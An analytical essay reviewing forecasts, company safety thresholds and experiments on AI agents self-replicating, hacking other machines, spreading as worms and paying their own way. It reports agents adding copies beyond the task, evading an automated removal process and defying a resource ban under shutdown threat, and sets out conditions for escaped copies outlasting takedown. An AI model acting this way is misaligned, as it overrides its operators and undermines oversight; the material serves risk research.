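The question would be much more useful for this dispute if it also required at least ten copies to still be running 90 days after a national cybersecurity agency published instructions for removing them. Wijk and Ngo would likely give that version different probabilities.

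Small differences in wording can also reverse an answer. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* requires a chain of only three computers, in which the AI on each one installs itself on the next against the owner's will. Suppose a criminal's AI worm spread through 30 home computers, with copies making further copies. The Manifold question would resolve YES, but the Metaculus question would resolve NO because it requires 50 devices.

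### Looser forecasts

In a 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Amodei said that AI could become able to "replicate and survive in the wild" anywhere from 2025 to 2028. His prediction includes survival, which the Metaculus question lacks, so it is closer to the real dispute. But it is much harder to judge, because he gave no probability and didn't specify how long the AI would have to survive or against whom. Because he said "could", he also wouldn't strictly be wrong if no AI had this ability by the end of 2028.

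Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* turned the remark into a bet but made it a worse prediction. The answer was YES if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had met the condition, so a company's own announcement would have been the only evidence. One user wrote that the chance of Amodei making such a claim was "the only reason I'm not betting it down to zero". The deadline was the end of the first year in Amodei's range, so a NO would hardly count against him.

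Metaculus' *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023) named a model and a judge, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. The 106 forecasters put the probability at 1.8%. That figure combines doubts about whether GPT-5 would appear in time, whether ARC would test it, and whether it would pass. In November 2025, METR looked back on its GPT-5 evaluation and said that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose a risk through rogue replication. The low forecast therefore looks right, but it isn't clear which doubts made it low. A question with a named judge should also specify who takes over if the organisation splits or changes its name.

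In February 2025, a third forecast, Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), had a median of 5 November 2026, but only two people had contributed to it, so the date deserves little weight.

### An ineradicable replicator by the end of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a participant in a forum discussion made two predictions. The first was that by the end of the year, an AI agent would be copying itself across the internet without human help and people would be unable to get rid of it "despite our best efforts". The second was that this would "mostly not impact daily life for anyone".

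The deadline is 31 December 2026, and by early December nobody seems to have reported such an agent. If one appeared in the last weeks of the year, people would struggle to agree whether the prediction had come true.

"Cannot eradicate" describes an inability, which nobody can observe directly. An investigator can only see that copies are still running after a certain amount of effort and time. Proving that every copy is gone is also hard, because one could lie dormant on a machine that nobody has checked.

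The phrase "best efforts" is worse. Another participant, who expected such an agent by July 2027, doubted that anyone would make a best effort, because most people would laugh at the agent and move on. The author agreed and suggested "a lot of handwringing and some token efforts" instead. This changes the prediction a great deal, because many people who side with Ngo would agree that a small, harmless agent could outlast token efforts.

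The two predictions are also hard to test together, because if an agent affects hardly anyone, people probably won't try hard enough to remove it to find out whether they can.

"Self-replicating" was also unclear. In replies, the author said that the copying had to happen without human help, but expected the first such agent to use models hosted by others and to copy its instructions and memories rather than any weights. Another participant gave a 30% chance that a small agent of this kind already existed, but nobody can score that estimate while any such agent remains unnoticed.

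A checkable version could look like this, with thresholds that the two sides might reasonably change:

| Part | Original wording | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "autonomously self-replicating AI agent on the internet" | An AI agent copies itself to at least 50 devices belonging to at least 10 owners, and at least one copy makes another, with no human directing the copying after release. The judges record whether the copies run their own model. |
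| Deadline | "By the end of this year" | Two independent security companies confirm the agent by 31 December 2026. |
| Effort | "despite our best efforts" | By 30 January 2027, a national cybersecurity agency or a large technology company announces a removal campaign with at least ten full-time staff. |
| Survival | "we cannot eradicate" | At least five copies are still running 60 days after the campaign begins. |
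| Effect | "mostly not impact daily life for anyone" | By the end of those 60 days, the agent has caused less than $100 million in damage and has not interrupted power, payments or hospital care for more than 10,000 people. |
| Judge | None | Three people, one chosen by each side and the third by those two |
| Probability | None | One for each of the four claims, given that the earlier ones hold |

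This turns two forecasts into four. Each is scored separately, because someone can be right that an agent will appear and wrong that it will survive. If nobody starts a removal campaign, the survival forecast is void. That outcome would still be worth recording, because people also disagree about whether anyone would try to remove escaped AIs.

This version's deadline is less than a month away, so it is mostly useful as a template. The same table with a deadline of July 2027 would test the second participant's forecast, and both sides still have time to commit to numbers.

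### Company thresholds as predictions

AI companies have also made predictions, usually without calling them that. If a company promises stronger safeguards once a model has a certain ability, it implies that weaker safeguards are good enough until then.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, defined early signs of self-replication ability as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy thus specified an event, a source of data and a response, though Anthropic was judging itself.

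One reader objected to defining the ability by the test. Under that definition, a model lacks the ability even if it failed only because the evaluators didn't manage to bring out what it could do. The reader suggested defining the ability in terms of the underlying capabilities and using the listed tasks to measure them. The objection is sound, but a company and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether a model has an underlying capability, while outsiders can check a score on a fixed list of tasks. It is probably better to keep the fixed score as the public forecast and let other evidence of the ability trigger the safeguards as well.

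Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger levels, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests kept changing. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also records that in October 2024 the replication threshold became a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer trigger the safeguards automatically. Anthropic had decided that the abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't require the next level of protection.

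The thresholds in the July 2026 version cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but no longer replication. Anthropic has also had to revise the automated research threshold, in April and again in July 2026, and says in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which is close to the opposite of pre-registration.

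OpenAI took a similar path. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, tracked model autonomy, including replication, as a category of risk. Since April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has tracked three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of "research categories", for areas that could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had downgraded key risk areas and that its list of changes was incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the company hadn't yet specified what it would do when a model reached the highest, "Critical" level.

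OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, again includes something close to survival. One example for the highest of its three loss-of-control tiers is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This example is closer to the dispute between Wijk and Ngo than most task suites are, because it includes opponents. But the tier as a whole describes a model that is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and an early AI could be good at evading removal while falling well short of that. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

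### METR's 20 hours

METR states its threshold as a time horizon in hours, meaning the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. From past trends, it calculated a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even a horizon approaching 20 hours too short for a model to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication.

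This prediction is well stated because it gives a figure, a date, a published method and an exception for sudden breakthroughs. It is weaker as a judgement because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

If a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes doubles every four months, as in the faster of METR's two trends, it grows to 20 hours in just under a year, by early November 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches 20 hours around July 2027. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the margin METR relied on in 2025 has shrunk a lot and may be gone.

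Passing 20 hours would not show that a model can survive on its own, however, because METR had only said what was too little. It expected rogue agents to need much more reliability, since they would have to deal with police and fraud investigators, and the 2025 model's horizon for succeeding 80% of the time was only about half an hour. The measurements are also least reliable around the 20-hour threshold. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured with real people, and the other times were estimated.

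### Choosing tripwires and changing them

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing thresholds of this kind, which he calls tripwires. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. A good tripwire, on his account,

- has a plausible story of harm behind it
- might need safeguards that are hard to put in place, so that planning ahead is worthwhile
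- could lead to very great damage without them, with at least a substantial chance of more than $10 billion or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion
- is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that could in principle be run and used for important decisions
- might be crossed fairly soon.

None of Karnofsky's six proposed tripwires is replication. The nearest is the automation of AI research. Replication seems to meet most of the criteria, but Ngo and METR disagree about whether it meets the one about damage. Karnofsky's discussion of fraud supports Ngo's position. He points out that early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, which would reduce the danger before the damage gets very large. Hosting companies could react to the first escaped agents in the same way.

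His idea of a limit eval is useful even to people who reject replication as a tripwire. Most replication tests are far easier than surviving a search. A limit eval for survival might give an agent a small budget and a network of consenting hosts, and pay a professional team to spend 90 days trying to remove it. If the team always eliminated the agent within a week, cheaper tests could wait. If the agent often survived the full 90 days, it would be hard to justify treating survival as hypothetical.

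Companies have good reasons to change a threshold before any model crosses it. Anthropic may well have been right that its 2023 threshold was too low to justify stronger safeguards, and Ngo would probably agree. Keeping a bad threshold only for consistency would waste effort that could go into better protection.

But the change also removes a chance to learn. The 2023 policy implied that a model passing half the tasks would be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If the threshold had stayed, outsiders could have seen when a model crossed it and whether the danger looked real. Instead the company revised its view without a public test, and outsiders can't easily tell why. A company has most reason to rethink a threshold as its models approach it, because by then it understands the risk better and the promise is about to become harder to keep.

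Medical researchers face the same problem when they need to change a trial that is already running. They may amend the plan, but they are supposed to date the change, explain it and keep the original visible. Anthropic does much of this in its changelog. It would do more if it also kept publishing each new model's score on the 2023 tasks after those tasks had stopped triggering anything under the policy. Anthropic could then change the policy as often as needed, and readers could still check the old forecast against each new model until one passed.

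## Evidence on whether models can copy themselves to new machines

Since 2023, researchers have gone from testing the separate skills that self-replication requires to letting agents spread through whole laboratory networks. Success rates have risen a lot, but in every study the researchers made some part of the task easy, so a success rate means little unless you know which part.

The oldest study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, is now mostly of historical interest. Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents, which made some progress on the harder of the 12 tasks but didn't complete them. The researchers warned that this couldn't rule out autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in the next generation of models, meaning those trained with perhaps 100 times as much effective computing power. They also expected that further training of the existing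 models could produce much more competent agents, even if that training wasn't aimed at ARA.

### Testing the parts separately

In *RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided the problem into four areas (resources, model weights, replication and persistence) and split these into 20 families of tasks. Its researchers ran all 86 tasks in a closed environment, using imitation payment services and cloud providers where possible.

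The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. Models could rent suitable cloud servers, make cryptocurrency payments, write programs that spread by themselves and copy out weights that had only simple protection. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money. The models failed completely at an identity check, and they struggled to copy out weights with more realistic defences and to set up agents that would keep running.

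These scores make models look more reliable than they are, because *RepliBench* uses pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model can score 50% by succeeding on only about 7% of attempts. An agent that had to complete one such task in each of the four areas would succeed about one time in 16 if it had ten attempts at each task, but only about one time in 50,000 if it had one. A real agent's chances would be somewhere in between, because it could retry a failed installation but perhaps not a failed theft of weights, which might alert the company.

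AISI argued that a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate, but didn't claim that a model that can do them all would manage the whole process. The suite is therefore better for ruling out self-replication than for detecting it.

The newest public scores seem to be those in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. AISI still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, this was partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources. No title in AISI's list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 mentions newer scores, so the published results probably don't cover any model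 released in 2026.

### Copying with everything prepared

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process at once in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told agents based on two open-weight models to replicate themselves. The agent using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B started a separate working copy in nine of ten trials, and the one using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so in five of ten. With so few trials, the true rates could plausibly be from 60% to 98% for Qwen and from 24% to 76% for Llama.

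The title overstates what these trials show, because the copy ran on the same computer as the original. The researchers had first seen an agent copy itself to a second machine on a local network, but for safety they ran the counted trials on a single isolated machine. In another demonstration, an agent copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to. The failures also show that these agents were fragile. One agent shut down its own model by mistake, and another started a dummy program and treated it as its model.

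The group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), was larger and used a somewhat harder test, in which the copy had to run in a separate virtual environment, though still on the same physical server. Of the 32 models tested, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded in 30%. Models with higher general ability tended to do better, with a correlation of about 0.69.

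Critics object that the agents in the Fudan trials had everything they needed. The researchers gave them login details for the target machine and a folder with the model's weights and startup scripts, and nobody tried to stop the agents. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence, and they usually fail once people fix the flaw they rely on. An AI would be more dangerous than a virus if it could then find another way in, but the Fudan trials don't test that.

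The objection is right about the danger, but it slightly understates what the second study showed. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of what to install, so the agents had to notice what was missing and find it. OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could do few of the key subtasks, yet weaker models in this study completed an entire process, though an easy one, which is some reason to distrust the companies' low scores from that period.

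### Agents that copied themselves unprompted

The agents in the Fudan trials had orders to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory studied what agents do without such orders. They put agents based on 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster, a group of computers managed as one. In one situation, the service had too much traffic. In the other, the agent had to keep the service available while an automated process kept removing running copies of it. Each model had ten trials in each situation.

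Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. But "replication" meant adding copies of the service, which is also how human engineers handle heavy traffic, and the cluster's own software installed the copies. Closed models such as Claude ran on outside servers, so their weights never moved.

The study is more useful as evidence on whether agents make more copies than a task requires. Under heavy traffic, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both added copies in every trial, but only Qwen made more than the task required, and it did so every time. When the automated process was removing copies, however, Claude made too many in 90% of trials. In 40%, it set up a separate version of the service that the process would not remove. Zhang and colleagues call this an escape, but the agent stayed inside a cluster it had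 permission to manage, and its job was to keep the service running.

The agents came closer to disobedience in one variant of the traffic test, where the instructions prohibited them from using any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini still added copies in two of ten trials, and in three when the instructions also threatened to shut it down if it failed. Zhang and colleagues see this as a concerning sign of self-preservation, but the difference is a single trial. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly, although their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 adding copies in all ten trials. The instructions were close to contradictory, though, since the agent had to relieve an overloaded service without using any of the cluster's resources.

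The same laboratory published the removal test again in February 2026, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The figures for the same 21 models are nearly identical, so this is one experiment reported twice. The report also covers newer models such as GPT-5.2, but not in its replication results. Most of the agents handled the threat badly, adding copies to a service that the removal process kept shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, setting up a separate version in 70% of trials.

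Both Shanghai papers are more about whether agents are inclined to copy themselves than whether they can. They show that some agents will make more copies than they need during ordinary work, which could matter inside an AI company. They provide little evidence on whether an agent could get its model running on a stranger's machine.

### Breaking in first

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, tested a harder version of the task. The agent had to break into the target machine before copying anything, and in some experiments the new copy then had to do the same to another machine. A run counted as a success if the model on the target answered requests.

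| Model | Runs without a refusal | Runs that left a working copy | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | Its own |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 (19%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 (13%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 (6%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 (16%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 (81%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |
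| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 (33%) | Qwen3.5-122B's |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing a Qwen model rather than copying itself, because Claude had no access to its own weights. If it spread this way in the wild, only the first step would have Claude's success rate, and every later step would depend on the weaker Qwen model.

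The percentages also leave out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and counting those, it succeeded in only 7%. The refusals wouldn't protect anyone from a determined criminal, because they were inconsistent.

Breaking in was easier than leaving a working copy. In the runs it didn't refuse, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target 64% of the time but left a working copy only 19% of the time. Claude Opus 4 took control in every run and left a copy in 6%. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 took control about as often, in 97% of runs, but was far better at setting up a model afterwards, which had been one of the main weaknesses AISI found in April 2025.

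Copies could also make copies, though less reliably. Palisade saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and used them as starting points. The copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second target and 6% at the third. In a separate run, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers stopped it after three hops. This single run shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

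The targets were much easier than real ones. Each had one simple planted weakness, no defences, and login details that real web applications rarely expose. Each also had hardware that could run the model, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that the main bottleneck outside a test environment would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

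That bottleneck could decide whether R, the average number of copies each agent makes, stays above 1. R is roughly an agent's success rate per attempt times the number of attempts it makes before removal. At a 6% success rate, an agent needs about 17 attempts to reach an R of 1. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and the paper cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so the agent might well have enough time, but it might not find enough targets. If it found only five suitable machines before removal, its R would be 0.3 and its population would die out.

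### A worm on 33 machines

The laboratory worm that Clark announced in *Import AI* comes closest to real conditions, because it had to find its own way through a varied network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 seven-day trials of the worm on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and smart devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

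On average it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper also reports that it exploited "73.8% of the network", but that figure is the share of identified weaknesses it exploited. It took control of 70% of the machines. The copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and for seven at most.

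Single attempts to take control succeeded 44% of the time, but other copies of the worm tried again later. The worm also took control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose weaknesses had become public only after the model's training. Owners can stop a traditional worm by fixing the few flaws it exploits. A worm that can read about new flaws and exploit them is harder to stop this way, although each fix still closes one route.

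A copy of the worm did not always include the model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. On the others, the worm's program ran without a model and sent its requests to a machine that had one. During the seven-day runs, even those five machines didn't host the model, because the team had only 30 GPUs and served all the networks from a shared pool. In a separate test with GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and started a copy in 69% of 32 attempts. The seven-day runs therefore don't show a worm running entirely on hijacked machines for a week, but the separate test makes this plausible.

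The researchers also had to write special tools for the copying, because their agent kept making errors when it set itself up on unfamiliar machines. With these tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. A criminal who builds a worm can write such tools too, so the study is just as relevant to deliberate release. But an agent that left its developer on its own initiative would have to write them itself.

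Guan and colleagues tested the worm on a network that was a worst case for defenders. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could use and could be reached from every other machine, and none had antivirus software, monitoring or an active firewall. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm did equally well on those, it would reach about two machines instead of 20, and possibly fewer, since it used each machine as a base for attacking the next. However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide, which a criminal would include.

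The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, which is slow for a worm and would give defenders time to react if they noticed it. Nobody in the experiment tried to remove it, so the claim that surviving copies could retake cleaned machines is based on the worm's design and hasn't been tested against defenders.

### Which claims have moved

The evidence has most strengthened the third claim in the chain, that an escaped AI finds hardware that can run it. Models have now installed and started themselves on unfamiliar machines, which removes one reason to doubt the claim. The worm also makes models' failure to pass identity checks in *RepliBench* less reassuring, because an agent that hijacks computers doesn't have to prove its identity to a seller. It remains doubtful whether there are enough suitable machines to hijack, since none of these studies measured that.

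The evidence on the second claim, about obtaining weights, has changed less. The claim is trivially true for open-weight models. None of these studies shows a leading closed model getting its own weights past realistic security. Palisade's results suggest that such a model could set up an open-weight model as a substitute, though the substitute would be less capable.

The results should barely affect anyone's view on removal, because all three positions would have predicted them. Ngo thought most humans could do tasks like those in ARA tests, so he had no reason to expect models to keep failing at them. Cotra's agents already have the company's hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gave an agent a 90% chance of copying itself across undefended machines by mid-2026 if escaped AIs could survive a serious search, and a 75% chance if they couldn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which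 would raise their probability that escaped AIs could survive such a search from 10% to about 12%.

O'Reilly's objection that moving such large files makes too much "noise" is also unresolved. Palisade's agents copied about 119 gigabytes each time they installed the larger Qwen model, but nobody was monitoring the network. The paper points out that large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI servers. O'Reilly could reply that such a transfer would be unusual on a server that has never hosted a model.

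The studies are stronger evidence about timing. One family of models went from 6% to 81% in nine months, which is very fast even on easy targets and makes the short timetables of people like Amodei easier to believe. His botnet would resemble the worm but be much larger and better hidden. But the models improved at setting up a model on a machine the agent already controlled, and that improvement may not carry over to finding targets or evading defenders.

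### A more telling test

None of these experiments measured how long a copy lasts once somebody wants it gone. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, at least rates persistence on a separate scale from replication, so a model that copies itself well but can't keep the copies running doesn't get credit for both. A limit eval for survival, in which a professional team tries to remove an agent that has a small budget, would measure this directly. To divide Wijk and Ngo, it could still take place in a sealed network, but a much larger and less helpful one than these studies used:

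- Perhaps 2% of the machines would have a usable weakness, and fewer still a suitable GPU. The agent would have to find them.
- Half of the runs would give the agent special copying tools, as a criminal might, and half would not.
- The researchers would report R before and after the team started work, the number of machines running their own model, and the time until the last copy was gone.

If R stayed above 1 for weeks after the clean-up began, Ngo would have to explain why defenders in the real world would do better than a professional team on a network it fully controlled. Hijacking would look like a poor way for an AI to survive if the team cleared the network within days in every run.

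The second result would do little to weaken Wijk's view, because he mostly expected agents to buy or rent their GPUs. The test would therefore also need mock hosting companies, some strict and some careless, where the agent could spend its budget. Otherwise, a win for the defenders would show only that agents have trouble hiding on stolen machines.

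## Evidence on whether a copy could pay its way and avoid removal

An agent that rents its hardware has to earn money as well as avoid removal. A copy that is removed quickly has little time to earn enough to pay for its replacement.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes how an agent might become independent in stages. It first covers its own costs, but while it runs on one host, shutting down that host stops it however much money it has. To get past this stage, it has to set up copies elsewhere. From then on a removal ends only one copy, and the whole line continues if

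λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them.

Suppose each copy sets up another every 10 days on average, a rate of 0.1 per day. If both rates stay constant, N₀ copies have an expected number after t days of

N(t) = N₀ × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

| Average time to removal | Removal rate per day | 100 copies after 180 days | After a year |
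|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.091 | 514 | about 2,760 |
| 10 days | 0.100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 days | 0.111 | 14 | about 2 |

A two-day difference in removal time determines whether the number of copies grows or falls nearly to zero. R is the creation rate divided by the removal rate, so it is 1.1 in the first row and 0.9 in the last.

The change is this large only because the two rates are close. If each copy made another every day, cutting the defenders' response time from 11 days to 9 would make almost no difference. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour or so to copy themselves, so a shortage of money or suitable machines probably keeps the creation rate low.

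The condition also describes an average, so a small group that meets it can still die out by bad luck. In this simple model, a line that starts from one copy with an R of 1.1 has about a 91% chance of eventually dying out, because an early removal can end it. Starting from 100 independent copies lowers that chance to less than 0.01%. If the first few escaped agents disappeared, that would be only weak evidence that later ones would too.

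### What it costs to keep running

In the 2024 forum discussion that Wijk and Ngo took part in, one participant estimated the hardware for a model with about 10 terabytes of weights. An agent would have to split it over 20 servers, each with eight H100 GPUs. *InferenceBench* (2026) uses a rental price of $1.99 an hour for one H100, from the rental company Runpod's price list. At that price, the estimate comes to

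20 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $1.99 ≈ $7,640 a day

or about $2.8 million a year.

Leading open-weight models can be much smaller. *Personality Self-Replicators* assumes that a large model has a terabyte of weights, which fits on two eight-GPU servers of this kind, each with 640 gigabytes of memory.

| What the agent runs on | Income needed per day to break even | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 servers (10 terabytes of weights) | $7,640 | $2.8 million |
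| 8 to 12 servers (the same model compressed to 5 terabytes) | $3,060 to $4,590 | $1.1 to $1.7 million |
| 2 servers (1 terabyte) | $764 | $279,000 |
| 1 server (up to about half a terabyte) | $382 | $139,000 |
| A model that a company hosts, at $1 an hour | $24 | $8,800 |

The last row uses the running cost that *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites for the model MiniMax M2.5. Heavier use of a better model costs more. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives peak prices from September for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, of $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written. At those prices, an agent that read 50 million tokens and wrote 2 million each day would pay about $74 a day.

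An agent that uses a company's model can run cheaply but risks being cut off, while one that runs its own model needs hundreds or thousands of dollars a day. Prices may fall further. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% since launch.

Independence looks more affordable if agents share hardware. The forum participant thought the 20 servers could process perhaps 15,000 tokens a second. If each agent used 50 tokens a second, 300 agents could share the cluster for about $25 a day each. But they would still have to find paying work for all 300, and they would all stop running if they lost the cluster.

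Besides rent, *Self-Sovereign Agent* counts outside tools, transaction fees, and failures and retries among an agent's costs. Failures could be expensive. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested how well 12 models spent a client's money on information, and estimated that the models wasted between $21 and $71 of every $100. Nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. The estimate is harsh because it counts the whole cost of a failed payment task as waste. Buying data also differs from renting a server. Still, an agent with a thin margin will struggle to cover its costs if it pays twice for the same thing.

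Removal adds another cost. Suppose each new copy costs $2,500 in lost deposits, wasted work and failed attempts. For the number of copies to stay level, each one has to pay for one replacement during its life:

income needed per day = running cost + (cost of a new copy ÷ days survived)

On one server, each copy would need to earn an average of $407 a day if copies last 100 days, $632 if they last 10 days, and $1,632 if they last 2 days. Defenders could therefore bankrupt a group without finding every copy if they shortened the average life enough. But a copy that nobody finds would still need only $382 a day, so this doesn't refute Wijk's claim that a few copies might survive.

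### What agents have earned

Nobody has published a trial in which an agent paid for its own hardware for months without human help. The closest evidence comes from researchers letting agents run small businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in the real world, set up many of these businesses.

| Business | Starting money or equipment | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven office vending machines, up to August 2025 | Andon Labs supplied the machines | More than $14,000 in sales and no meaningful profit | Staff restocked the machines and regularly intervened |
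| Anthropic's office shops, second phase, up to December 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the shops | Weeks with losses mostly disappeared | People checked purchases, delivered goods and sorted out disputes |
| A café in Stockholm, from April 2026 | $21,000 | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent in about four weeks | Baristas ran the café day to day |
| A shop in San Francisco, from April 2026 | $100,000 | $60,000 left after five months | Clerks looked after the shop |

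The early vending machines mostly failed because their agents were too accommodating to customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The machines had a harder time than most small businesses because their customers worked at AI and technology companies, and several a day tried to fool the agents.

Better models, better tools and stricter procedures helped the agent in the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). It had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which made its prices higher and more realistic. But Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed a great deal of human support. An agent could also sell snacks at a profit without earning enough to cover the cost of the model.

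The 2026 businesses did worse by that higher standard. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café's agent arranged permits, electricity and suppliers competently, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs hoped that the early losses came from setup costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the agent's token costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue. Ten customers a day would each have to spend about $38 to cover the rent on one eight-GPU server.

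The San Francisco shop's revenue was also far below its token costs, according to the SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Its balance fell by roughly $270 a day.

Shops are an imperfect guide to how escaped AIs would fare, since an escaped AI would have no reason to run one. Rent and wages make a shop harder to run than an online business, but these agents had a legal owner, a bank account and people to do the physical work, none of which an escaped AI could count on. The agents also did some of the work well. Fortune (2026) describes the café's lead agent advertising for a barista, interviewing applicants by phone and making offers by itself.

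Agents do much better in simulations. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran a coffee roaster for a simulated 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about $15,900 and used $42 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra made $14,400 and used $116. The contrast with the café suggests that computing costs are a minor problem when customers are easy to find. But even Claude's simulated profit of about $177 a day wouldn't cover the rent for one eight-GPU server.

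A copy could earn money by trading without finding customers, but it would still need to trade well. In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether trading agents' decisions earn back their cost. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked poor assets and GLM-4.7 traded at bad times. More capital and more frequent trading only amplified or weakened the effect of an agent's decisions, so a bad trader wouldn't become viable just by starting with more money.

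*Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions a few agents that earned money. One reportedly made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, enough to pay for a hosted model but not for a server. Others hold their own cryptocurrency, and the BBC called one of them, Truth Terminal, a crypto millionaire. Most such agents depend on issuing novelty coins, which can bring in a lot of money once but is an unreliable source of income. People also built and promoted these agents.

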